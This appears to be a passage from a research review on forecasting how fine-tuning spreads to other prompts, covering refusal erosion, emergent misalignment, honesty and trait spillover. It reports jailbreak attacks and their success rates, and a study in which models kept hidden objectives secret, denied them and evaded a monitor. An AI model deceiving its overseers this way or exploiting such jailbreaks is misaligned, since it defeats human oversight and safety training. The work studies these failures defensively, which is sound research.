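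Activation similarity was slightly better than gradients at finding examples that weaken refusals in Alpaca, and much worse in Dolly. On the maths problems of GSM8K, it ranked the data in the wrong order. The model complied with 18% of harmful requests after training on the 100 highest-ranked examples and 47% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. The gradient score got the order right, with compliance of 53% for the top 100 and 19% for the bottom 100. But the gradient ranking on Alpaca may partly reflect format, since many of the top examples were lists or maths problems. Training on 100 randomly chosen maths problems from Alpaca raised compliance to 56%, not far below the 66.5% for the gradient selection.

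### Later tests of the ranking

Results on newer models are mixed. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples that each method ranked as most dangerous, then fine-tuned three models on the rest. Their own method uses activations instead of gradients. It finds the direction in the starting model's activations that separates compliant answers from refusals, then measures how far each training answer lies along it, relative to the model's state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that succeeded.

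| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.8 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Nothing removed | 23.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Removed by gradient score | 17.8 | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| Removed by activation score | 14.3 | 32.5 | 26.8 |

The experiment had no control with randomly removed examples, so some of each reduction could come from training on less data. Less data cannot explain the gap between the two methods, because both removed the same number of examples. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient score does badly because it covers only the first ten tokens of each answer. Activations also worked in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, on a model that had learned during DPO to comply with some requests it used to refuse. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and then retraining significantly reduced this compliance.

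The original effect may also be weaker on current models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on the 100 Alpaca examples from the 2024 work. On one benchmark, average ratings were between 1.04 and 1.59 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), compared with 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data.

### Filtering Tulu 3

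The cost of computing a gradient for every example had kept these filters to small datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compressed the gradients enough to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. The gradient for each layer is a large matrix. They multiply it on both sides by fixed random matrices, which leaves 32 × 32 numbers, and approximate the result by the product of two vectors, u and v. This takes 64 numbers per layer. The similarity of two examples is

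s(z, z′) = the sum over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′)

They leave out the curvature correction and use only the model's last four blocks, which avoids most of the gradient computation. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues then compared the training examples with 43,469 unsafe answers, which they had taken from another dataset, SafeRLHF, and grouped into clusters. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to these answers and called the rest SafeTulu. This ranking is available before fine-tuning, unlike the Overlap Score, which can only be computed from the finished weight change.

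They fine-tuned models from three families on SafeTulu and on four alternatives: all of Tulu 3, and three versions of it with 20% removed. The removed examples were chosen at random, by a language model that judged each example's safety, or by He and colleagues' gradient score. Each cell in the table gives two attacks' success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The first number is for GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The second is for ActorBreaker, which leads up to the request over several turns of conversation.

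| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| Language-model judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Earlier gradient score | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
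| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every column. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. In absolute terms, GCG's success rate fell by 5 to 11 percentage points and ActorBreaker's by 3 to 7. General abilities stayed about the same. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts changed by less than four points in each model, although the measurements were too noisy to rule out a small rise in over-refusal.

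The comparison with the judge depends on how much data the filter removes. On Llama 3.2 1B, Reddy and colleagues tried several fractions:

| Share removed | GCG success, gradient filter | GCG success, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

At 5% and 10%, the difference between the two is within the noise. At 20%, the gradient filter does better, presumably because Tulu 3 contains little that a judge would recognize as unsafe. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, where the bad advice was obvious from the text, a language-model judge was the best filter.

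It is not clear why SafeTulu works so well. Its score uses only unsafe answers as a reference, and this version failed for He and colleagues. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to make the model safer, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A score without a refusal term would be expected to do this, because a refusal and a compliant answer to similar requests share many features. Losing those refusals should have made the models less safe, but attacks became less successful. The remaining refusals may have been enough, or the other removed data may have weakened safety more than the lost refusals would have strengthened it.

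Reddy and colleagues did not compare their filter with one based on activations. Since such a filter beat the earlier gradient score in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the SafeTulu results do not show that gradients are needed.

### Predicting which maths questions a model will newly answer

While choosing settings for their method, Reddy and colleagues ran a test that is much closer to a forecast of reach. They fine-tuned a model on maths problems and recorded which test questions it newly answered correctly. They then computed a compressed gradient for each training and test problem paired with its answer, and scored each test question by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the nearest training problem.

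With gradients from the last four blocks, the ROC-AUC was 0.684, so a question the model had newly learned to answer scored higher than another question about 68% of the time. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight gave little improvement over four.

This test compares untrained prompts after a single fine-tune, which the retraining tests of influence functions did not do. It supports the idea that gradients contain information about where training will spread, but an AUC of 0.684 is modest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts change, and the scores of changed and unchanged prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The 100 highest-scoring prompts would then include about 24 of those that change, compared with 10 for a random selection.

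There are also reasons to expect the same method to work less well on refusals. Reddy and colleagues used this AUC to choose the number of blocks, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. They report no comparison with text similarity, activation similarity or the starting model's own probability of a correct answer, and any of these might predict as well. For example, a question the model could almost answer before training is a likely new success. The training and test problems were all maths, so the result may not extend to prompts unlike the training data.

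### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues' other test concerns emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while fine-tuning on secure code does not. The researchers took 6,000 examples of each kind of code and collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models that others had already fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then scored each code example by its average gradient similarity to the harmful answers. The AUC measures how well this score separates insecure from secure code.

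The abstract reports an AUC "as high as 0.865", which was for the fine-tuned Mistral model. For the fine-tuned Qwen model it was 0.604. An appendix gives the results for the same models before fine-tuning, and for harmful answers taken from the other model:

| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
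| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

A forecaster has only the models in the "before" column, where the results are close to chance. With 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error in the AUC is about 0.005, so the 0.431 for Mistral probably reflects a real difference between the two kinds of code. But a developer who used this score would have wrongly judged the secure code slightly more dangerous. Even the "before" results use information that a forecaster would not have, because the harmful answers came from the fine-tuned models.

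Qwen's gradients did distinguish the two kinds of code, since reversing their ranking would raise the AUC from 0.247 to 0.753. But a developer could not have known before training to reverse it. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, so the choice of model can reverse the ranking.

Either feature learning or changing residuals could explain the change during fine-tuning. Feature learning is a natural explanation because the connection between insecure code and harmful answers seems to form as the model trains. But these are gradients of the training error, so they depend on the residuals as well as the kernel. Fine-tuning makes insecure code more likely, which changes the residuals on both kinds of code even if the kernel stays fixed. Measuring the kernel separately would show which was responsible. The test also used only the last four blocks,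 and the full gradients might have done better before fine-tuning.

The weak results may not contradict *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which found that the first gradient step was already coupled to the harmful behaviour. The two kinds of code could both be coupled to it at the start, so comparing them would reveal little. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) did find that gradient scores hold up better than activation scores when the training data is far from the behaviour of interest, but those gradients also came from fine-tuned models.

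SafeTulu's filter worked with a model that had not been fine-tuned on the data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this task was easier than the insecure-code one, because insecure code is linked more indirectly to harmful answers to unrelated questions. SafeTulu's reference answers were also responses to harmful requests, the behaviour that the attacks tested. Forecasting how refusals spread to paraphrases may be more like the SafeTulu case, and forecasting broad changes in character more like the insecure-code case.

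### Refusal loss as a signal

Wang and colleagues study refusal loss, a simpler quantity that can be computed without gradients. A prompt's refusal loss is the negative log-probability, per token, that the starting model assigns to a fixed refusal. If a harmless training prompt has a low refusal loss, the model tends to refuse it, and training on a helpful answer has to overcome that tendency.

One study compared four harmless datasets with the same underlying tasks, answers and size. The lower a dataset's average refusal loss, the more harmful the model's answers to harmful requests became after fine-tuning on it. This order held across all four datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the study did only one training run per dataset.

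Refusal loss roughly measures the residual in the one-step formula, which is how hard training pushes against refusing, but it doesn't measure how far that push spreads. In a separate comparison of nine datasets, the starting model's refusal rate on the training prompts had almost no relation to later compliance with harmful requests (a Spearman correlation of 0.10). Wang and colleagues attribute this to a model sometimes being able to fit such data by learning a narrow exception, without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. They cannot tell in advance whether an arbitrary dataset allows this.

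A kernel should supply some of the missing information, because it measures how strongly the training prompts are coupled to harmful requests. But if the narrow exception depends on a feature the model learns during training, the kernel computed before training will overestimate the spread. Wang and colleagues did not compare refusal loss with gradient products, so it is unknown whether the two together would predict more than either alone.

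To reduce over-refusal, developers add harmless prompts that a model tends to refuse, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues' repair of this kind let more attacks through. Refusal loss could also help identify which repair data to test for safety first.

### Why a useful ranking is not a calibrated forecast

A forecast is calibrated if, for example, margins predicted to fall by 2 fall by about 2 on average. Filtering requires much less accuracy. If removing the top-ranked examples makes a model safer than removing random ones does, the top-ranked examples as a group do more damage than average. The individual scores can still be too large or too small, and many examples can be ranked in the wrong order.

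Even the order of the scores can depend on how researchers scale the gradients. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimated how single steps on 200 training pairs would change a simple model of refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. Dividing by gradient length gave scores that correlated at −0.80 with the original ones and reversed the expected order of refusals and helpful answers.

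A ranking also has no zero point. A calibrated score would be positive for examples that weaken refusals and negative for those that strengthen them, so a developer would know where to stop removing data. The SafeTulu score had no such cutoff, and Reddy and colleagues found by retraining that the benefit had disappeared at 40% removal.

A developer also cannot predict the effect of removing data by adding up the scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it, whereas it would have fallen by about nine points if the effects were additive.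 Training on a random 5% of the data produced at least as much misalignment as training on the whole set. The influence scores ranked groups of examples well, but their sum would have badly overestimated the effect of removing data.

The same work shows that a high AUC for finding bad examples is a poor guide to how much removing them will help. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores, yet filtering by influence was at least as effective. Scores for individual examples also transferred poorly between models. On car advice, most models' scores correlated with each other at 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two topics some correlations were negative, whereas two training runs of the same model gave 0.75 to 0.85. When a small Qwen model successfully filters data for other model families, it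 is therefore probably relying on broad differences between groups of examples.

Finally, these filters average over many unwanted answers and give one score per training example, but forecasting reach requires one score per untrained prompt. Reddy and colleagues' stored gradients could provide these scores with little extra work. A developer could sum the compressed gradients of all the training examples, layer by layer, and take the inner product of the total with the gradient of each prompt's refusal margin. Comparing the results with the measured changes after fine-tuning would extend the maths test to refusals.

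## Honesty and other traits: measured spread and rival forecasts

Refusals suit gradient methods because most use similar words. Honest answers differ from one question to the next, so the gradients of honesty training probably have less in common. Several groups have measured how far honesty training spreads, but none tried to forecast the spread with a kernel or influence functions. Other researchers have forecast the spread of traits such as narcissism, sycophancy and giving unsafe advice using predictors that need no gradients, and a kernel forecast would have to compete with these.

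### How far honesty training spreads

An early experiment used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models on the benchmark while holding out one category of questions, such as misconceptions or specialist subjects like law and nutrition. The fine-tuned models were more truthful than the original ones on the held-out category. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so they probably resembled each other in style.

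Li, Phuong and Tan found that honesty can spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their 770 short conversations about admitting factual errors, then tested it and the original model on tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. The system prompt gave the models a hidden objective and told them to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. The fine-tuned model admitted to an objective it didn't have at most 1% of the time, so it had not just learned to confess to everything.

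Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, and questions about whether the model's answers were harmful worked least well. Li, Phuong and Tan suggest that some of the objectives were not obviously harmful, and that earlier safety training may have made the model reluctant to call itself unsafe. The model also denied more when open-ended questions replaced the opening multiple-choice question.

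Honesty about the objective did not change what the model did, either. It completed hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. A forecast that treats honesty as a single trait would miss these differences. Gradients could in principle give a separate forecast for each question, but outside researchers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 only through OpenAI's interface, which does not provide them.

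Reinforcement learning can also spread honest behaviour across subjects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented an OpenAI model's ordinary training with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and fairness. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute but without these conversations. Deception decreased in other subjects even when the added conversations were only about health. Since the training rewarded several traits at once, the results do not isolate the effect of rewarding honesty.

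Training on falsehoods has had less consistent effects. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually affected other behaviour in almost the same way as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the models' knowledge only weakly affected unrelated dishonesty. Without the comparison with true reasoning, researchers could easily have mistaken the ordinary effects of fine-tuning for spreading dishonesty.

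Fine-tuning on something unrelated to honesty can also damage it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for a specialist domain may stop admitting the limits of their knowledge, even though they can still recognise those limits internally. Resetting a selected group of neurons to their earlier values, with some compensation for the new task, restored much of the honesty.

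Some evidence suggests that training on false answers changes how models represent honesty. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used probes to distinguish honest from dishonest conditions in the activations of five models. The best probes had an ROC-AUC of 0.73 to 0.84 before fine-tuning on incorrect answers, and fine-tuning raised this by 0.16 to 0.28. In four of the models, probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked almost perfectly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If this change is feature learning, the kernel from before fine-tuning would be a poor guide to how such a fine-tune affects untrained prompts. But the paper acknowledges that the probes may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning itself.

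Success on two sets of exam-style questions may not extend to other kinds of lie either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies.

### Truthfulness and broader misalignment

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that loss of truthfulness and emergent misalignment are partly independent, whereas they should occur together if honesty were part of one general disposition to behave well. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds, and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs, and scores on a 240-prompt benchmark covering harm, deception, power-seeking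 and similar topics fell in seven. Five runs showed both effects. With about 24 runs, nearly four would be expected to show both even if the effects were unrelated.

The two effects also differed in timing. In the runs with emergent misalignment, truthfulness declined closely in step with how much of the coding task the model had learned (median correlation 0.85), while broader misalignment had almost no correlation with it (0.04). In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the broader score stayed near that of the secure-code model until step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task, and then fell sharply.

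Gradients at the start of fine-tuning should therefore forecast the loss of truthfulness better than they forecast the broader misalignment. The late fall in the broader score resembles the effect of the curvature coupling in the Alignment Instability Condition. But it could also come from a steady change in the model's probabilities that affects its answers only after crossing a threshold.

Some models may be more susceptible than others, whatever the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, 10 of the 12 models gave the same result on TruthfulQA as they had with code. Six became less truthful after both kinds of training and four after neither. The pattern is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests a simple baseline forecast: a model that lost truthfulness in one fine-tune will lose it in the next.

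### The trait spillover matrix

Hunter and colleagues measured spillover between 24 traits, including honesty combined with humility, narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured the change in all the others. They used four methods to strengthen a trait: a system prompt that asked for it, eight example answers placed in the prompt, SFT on 50 example answers, and GRPO with a judge model's rating of the trait as the reward.

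The experiments used Nemotron-3-Super-120B and two versions of Qwen3.5-9B (the base model and the chat model made from it), with one run for each combination. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of 240 runs because the target trait had hardly changed. One of these was the SFT run meant to make the Qwen chat model more honest and humble.

The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the SFT spillovers, by Spearman correlation across all pairs of different traits.

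| Forecast of SFT spillover | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same trait in the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of SFT on other traits in the same model | 0.58 |
| GRPO on the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| SFT on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
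| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires fine-tuning other models on the same data, which could save effort if those models are much smaller. Among the methods that need no training, system prompts gave the best overall result. Example answers in the prompt worked even better for the Qwen base model (0.67) but worked poorly for its chat version (0.16).

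The average effect of training on other traits, which Hunter and colleagues call drift, did as well as system prompts, even though it barely depends on which trait the developer is training. In the Qwen chat model, drift moved the traits back towards the base model. Its correlation with the difference between the two versions was 0.88 across the 24 traits. On average, SFT made the chat model refuse fewer harmful requests, care less about the user and claim more often to be sentient.

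Much of the spillover may therefore be the loss of earlier training. A kernel forecast with a correlation of 0.5 could be predicting only this drift. To show that it captures the effect of particular training data, the forecast would have to predict the spillover that remains after subtracting the drift.

The source of the training answers is another possible predictor. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but the correlation for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance. A developer who plans to use refusals written by another model could measure that model's traits beforehand.

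Training a model on one trait can have unwelcome side effects, even when that trait belongs to a group that usually goes together. A factor analysis grouped honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Yet SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on average and made the models more punitive.

### The symmetry test

Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training it to be narcissistic lowered its honesty and humility by only 0.08. To see how common such asymmetry is, Hunter and colleagues used each spillover to predict the one in the opposite direction. The correlation between predicted and measured spillovers was 0.18 for SFT and 0.56 for GRPO.

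If a fixed, symmetric kernel determined the spread, one might expect high correlations for both methods. The difference also seems to fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes more under SFT than under reinforcement learning. But the test is indirect, because the kernel's symmetry applies to a pair of prompts with specified outputs. Training on narcissism uses 50 example answers, and a judge measures the effect on honesty by rating new answers to other questions. The reverse experiment uses different examples and questions, so it involves different kernel values.

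The residuals can differ too, because a model that is already honest has little left to learn from honesty training. Hunter and colleagues partly allowed for this by excluding pairs where a trait was already near the end of its scale and the reverse effect was close to zero.

Drift can also hide a symmetric coupling. Suppose any fine-tune lowers trait A by 1 and raises trait B by 1, and the coupling means that training either trait also raises the other by 0.3. Training A then changes B by +1.3, but training B changes A by −0.7. Subtracting the drift from each result would recover the 0.3. Hunter and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could repeat the test with this correction.

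The higher correlation for GRPO does not show that the kernel is fixed. Narcissism and power-seeking overlap in meaning, for instance, so training one would probably raise the other under any explanation based on similarity. Matelsky and colleagues came closer to testing the kernel's symmetry in an experiment with single training examples, and they found mostly asymmetric effects in a language model.

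### Activation distance before training

To forecast reach, a developer also needs to know which prompts will get different answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether activations in the starting model could predict this. They used 12 combinations of a model and a dataset of insecure code or bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. The test prompts were 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

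For each prompt, they took the starting model's activation at the last token in a middle layer and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the training produced the pattern.

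However, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and calculated the −0.73 correlation from the bin averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts at a similar distance. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is independent, a correlation of −0.73 between bins of 20 corresponds to only about −0.23 between single prompts. Distance would then be useful for finding groups of at-risk prompts, but much less useful for identifying individual ones.

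They also report the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. The correlation was negative across many layers, so choosing the best one did not create the pattern, but a forecaster who had to choose the layer in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Another possible explanation is how open-ended the prompts were. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data. This was not true of insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain every result. Li and colleagues do not report how well open-endedness alone would predict harmfulness.

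The choice of distance also matters. For a Gemma model trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign because it mostly reflected the length of the activation vector. Awasthi and colleagues found a similar problem with Euclidean distance in much smaller models.

System prompts did well in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, but they may help predict which traits a fine-tune will change more than which prompts it will affect. When Li and colleagues told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. Activation distance has limits too, since it did not reliably predict the effect of rewording a question.

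Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a regression on the starting model's activations to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to each prompt would be. On prompts left out of the fit, R-squared was between 0.2 and 0.5. Each prompt's score was an average over 50 or 100 answers, which removes much of the randomness of sampling.

Fitting the regression requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can only be done after training. A developer who has tested a few hundred prompts could then use it to estimate the results for thousands more. The regression also predicts the final score instead of the change from fine-tuning, so some of its success may come from prompts that tend to receive worse answers regardless of fine-tuning. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the pretrained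 model's.

### The in-domain to out-of-domain line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at whole subject areas. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared in that domain and in others, such as do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

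Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The slope β measures how strongly the rate in the other domain responds to the rate in the training domain. For example, with α = −0.3 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 38% of DIY questions. If the medical rate were 90%, the DIY forecast would be 68%.

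Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R-squared was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about ten percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had a negative R-squared. The lowest was −6.81 because the measured rates hardly varied, though the error in that test was only 14 points.

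This forecast requires measuring, after training, how often the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in the training domain. A developer could use a target rate instead but would not know whether the run would reach it. The method also needs earlier fine-tunes of other models on the same pair of domains. It is most useful for estimating results in domains where the developer has not yet tested the new model. Mukherjee and colleagues did not study refusals, so it is unknown whether refusal training follows similar lines.

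Most training settings moved models along the line without changing its slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, varying the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the slopes by at most 0.13. Settings that reduced spread therefore generally also reduced learning in the training domain. This agrees with the spillover bound by Awasthi and colleagues, in which keeping the parameters close to their starting values does not necessarily reduce side effects.

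The choice of layers had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice spread less if those layers were later in the model. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. They also compared runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe advice in the training domain. When that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers gave a lower rate in the other domain in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

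The reason for the difference is unknown, but a researcher could use kernels to investigate it by computing the gradient overlap between medical and DIY questions separately for each group of layers. If gradient overlap explains the spread, it should be higher in the early layers, relative to the overlap among the medical questions themselves. The result also suggests another problem with computing the kernel from only the last few layers, because unsafe advice spreads least from those layers.

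### Comparing the predictors

| Predictor | What it needs | Forecast for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tune on other models (Hunter and colleagues) | Fine-tunes of other models | Trait | Correlation 0.71 |
| System prompt (Hunter and colleagues) | Answers from the starting model | Trait | Correlation 0.58 |
| Drift (Hunter and colleagues) | Other fine-tunes of the same model | Trait | Correlation 0.58 |
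| Claude Opus 5.5 (Hunter and colleagues) | Descriptions of the traits and tests | Trait | Correlation about 0.35 |
| Reverse spillover (Hunter and colleagues) | A fine-tune on the other trait | Trait | Correlation 0.18 for SFT, 0.56 for GRPO |
| Activation distance (Li and colleagues) | Activations from the starting model | Bins of up to 20 prompts | Correlation −0.73 |
| Regression on activations (Zhang and colleagues) | Starting activations and scores after training | Single prompt | R-squared 0.2 to 0.5 |
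| Probit line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | A rate measured after training and earlier fine-tunes of other models | Domain | Median R-squared 0.67 for unsafe advice, 0.94 for sycophancy |

These results don't give a single ranking of the methods, because the outcomes differ and because an average over 20 prompts or a whole domain is easier to predict than the answer to one prompt. Of the methods that need only the starting model, system prompts have the best evidence for predicting traits, and activation distance has the best evidence for predicting results on groups of prompts. The regression by Zhang and colleagues is the only method here that predicts results on single prompts, and it needs results from the fine-tuned model.

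None of these studies compared a kernel forecast with its other predictors. Li and colleagues name gradient matching as a measure for future work. The nearest comparison is Chen and colleagues' signed gradient forecast for refusals, which had correlations of 0.24 to 0.37 across individual prompts. These are close to the rough estimate for activation distance without bins, which is 0.23 in absolute value. But the gradient forecast covered only one training step, which made the task easier.

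Comparing gradient scores directly with activation distance would not require new fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues have published their fine-tuned models and most of the starting models are openly available. A researcher could compute gradient scores for the 822 prompts from the starting models and compare the two measures prompt by prompt. The change in harmfulness would be a better outcome to predict than the final rating, because it removes differences between prompts that existed before training.

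## Refusals on reworded, jailbreak and translated prompts

Refusal training spreads too far when it causes over-refusal, but on rewordings, jailbreaks and translations of harmful requests it often doesn't spread far enough.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute many of these failures to what they call mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from far more text, and far more varied text, than developers use for safety training. It can therefore follow requests in languages, formats and styles that the safety data didn't cover, and it may answer them as if it had had no safety training. They distinguish this from competing objectives, where refusing a prompt conflicts with something else that training rewarded, such as following harmless instructions.

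Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of harmful prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both models are now outdated, but the hypothesis does not depend on them. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models could make mismatched generalization worse, because the safety data may not cover their new abilities.

Mismatched generalization corresponds to a low kernel value between the new prompt and the harmful training prompts, as for translation E in the earlier worked example. Competing objectives would appear as a high kernel value between the new prompt and the ordinary instructions that the model learned to follow. Suppose a jailbreak starts at a margin of −2 and has kernel values of 0.3 with harmful prompt A and 0.6 with ordinary prompt B from that example. Training on A raises the jailbreak's margin by 1.56, but training on B lowers it by 0.62, so the chance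 of refusal rises from 12% to only 26%. Without B in the training set, the chance of refusal would reach 38%.

### What safety fine-tuning changes in the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety fine-tuning works in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some content, and its safety depended on the combination, just as a request to design a bomb is unsafe but a request to design a bicycle is not. They applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unsafe answers. They repeated some of the measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by comparing the pretrained models with Meta's chat versions, although those differ in more than safety training.

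Safety fine-tuning separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. The change in the weights, ΔW, acted mainly along a few directions in activation space. Unsafe inputs had large components in those directions and safe inputs had almost none, so the fine-tune changed how the model processed unsafe inputs but had little effect on safe ones. Adding more than the full ΔW to the original weights made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks, and it still handled safe inputs well.

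Successful jailbreak inputs had activations like those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. One class of jailbreak was designed as a case of mismatched generalization, using task symbols that were missing from the safety data but had the same meaning as symbols in it. The classes that succeeded more often also looked more like safe inputs. After the strongest DPO training, success rates ranged from 31.5% for one class to 97.2% for another. The activation analysis covered only successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same measurement could be used to identify dangerous inputs in advance.

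This fits the earlier point that a weight matrix contributes no coupling between two prompts whose activations are orthogonal. But Jain and colleagues used the final weight change, and fine-tuning had helped form the clusters. A forecaster has only the starting activations. If a jailbreak's activations start close to those of harmful requests and fine-tuning moves them into the safe cluster, the starting kernel will wrongly predict a refusal.

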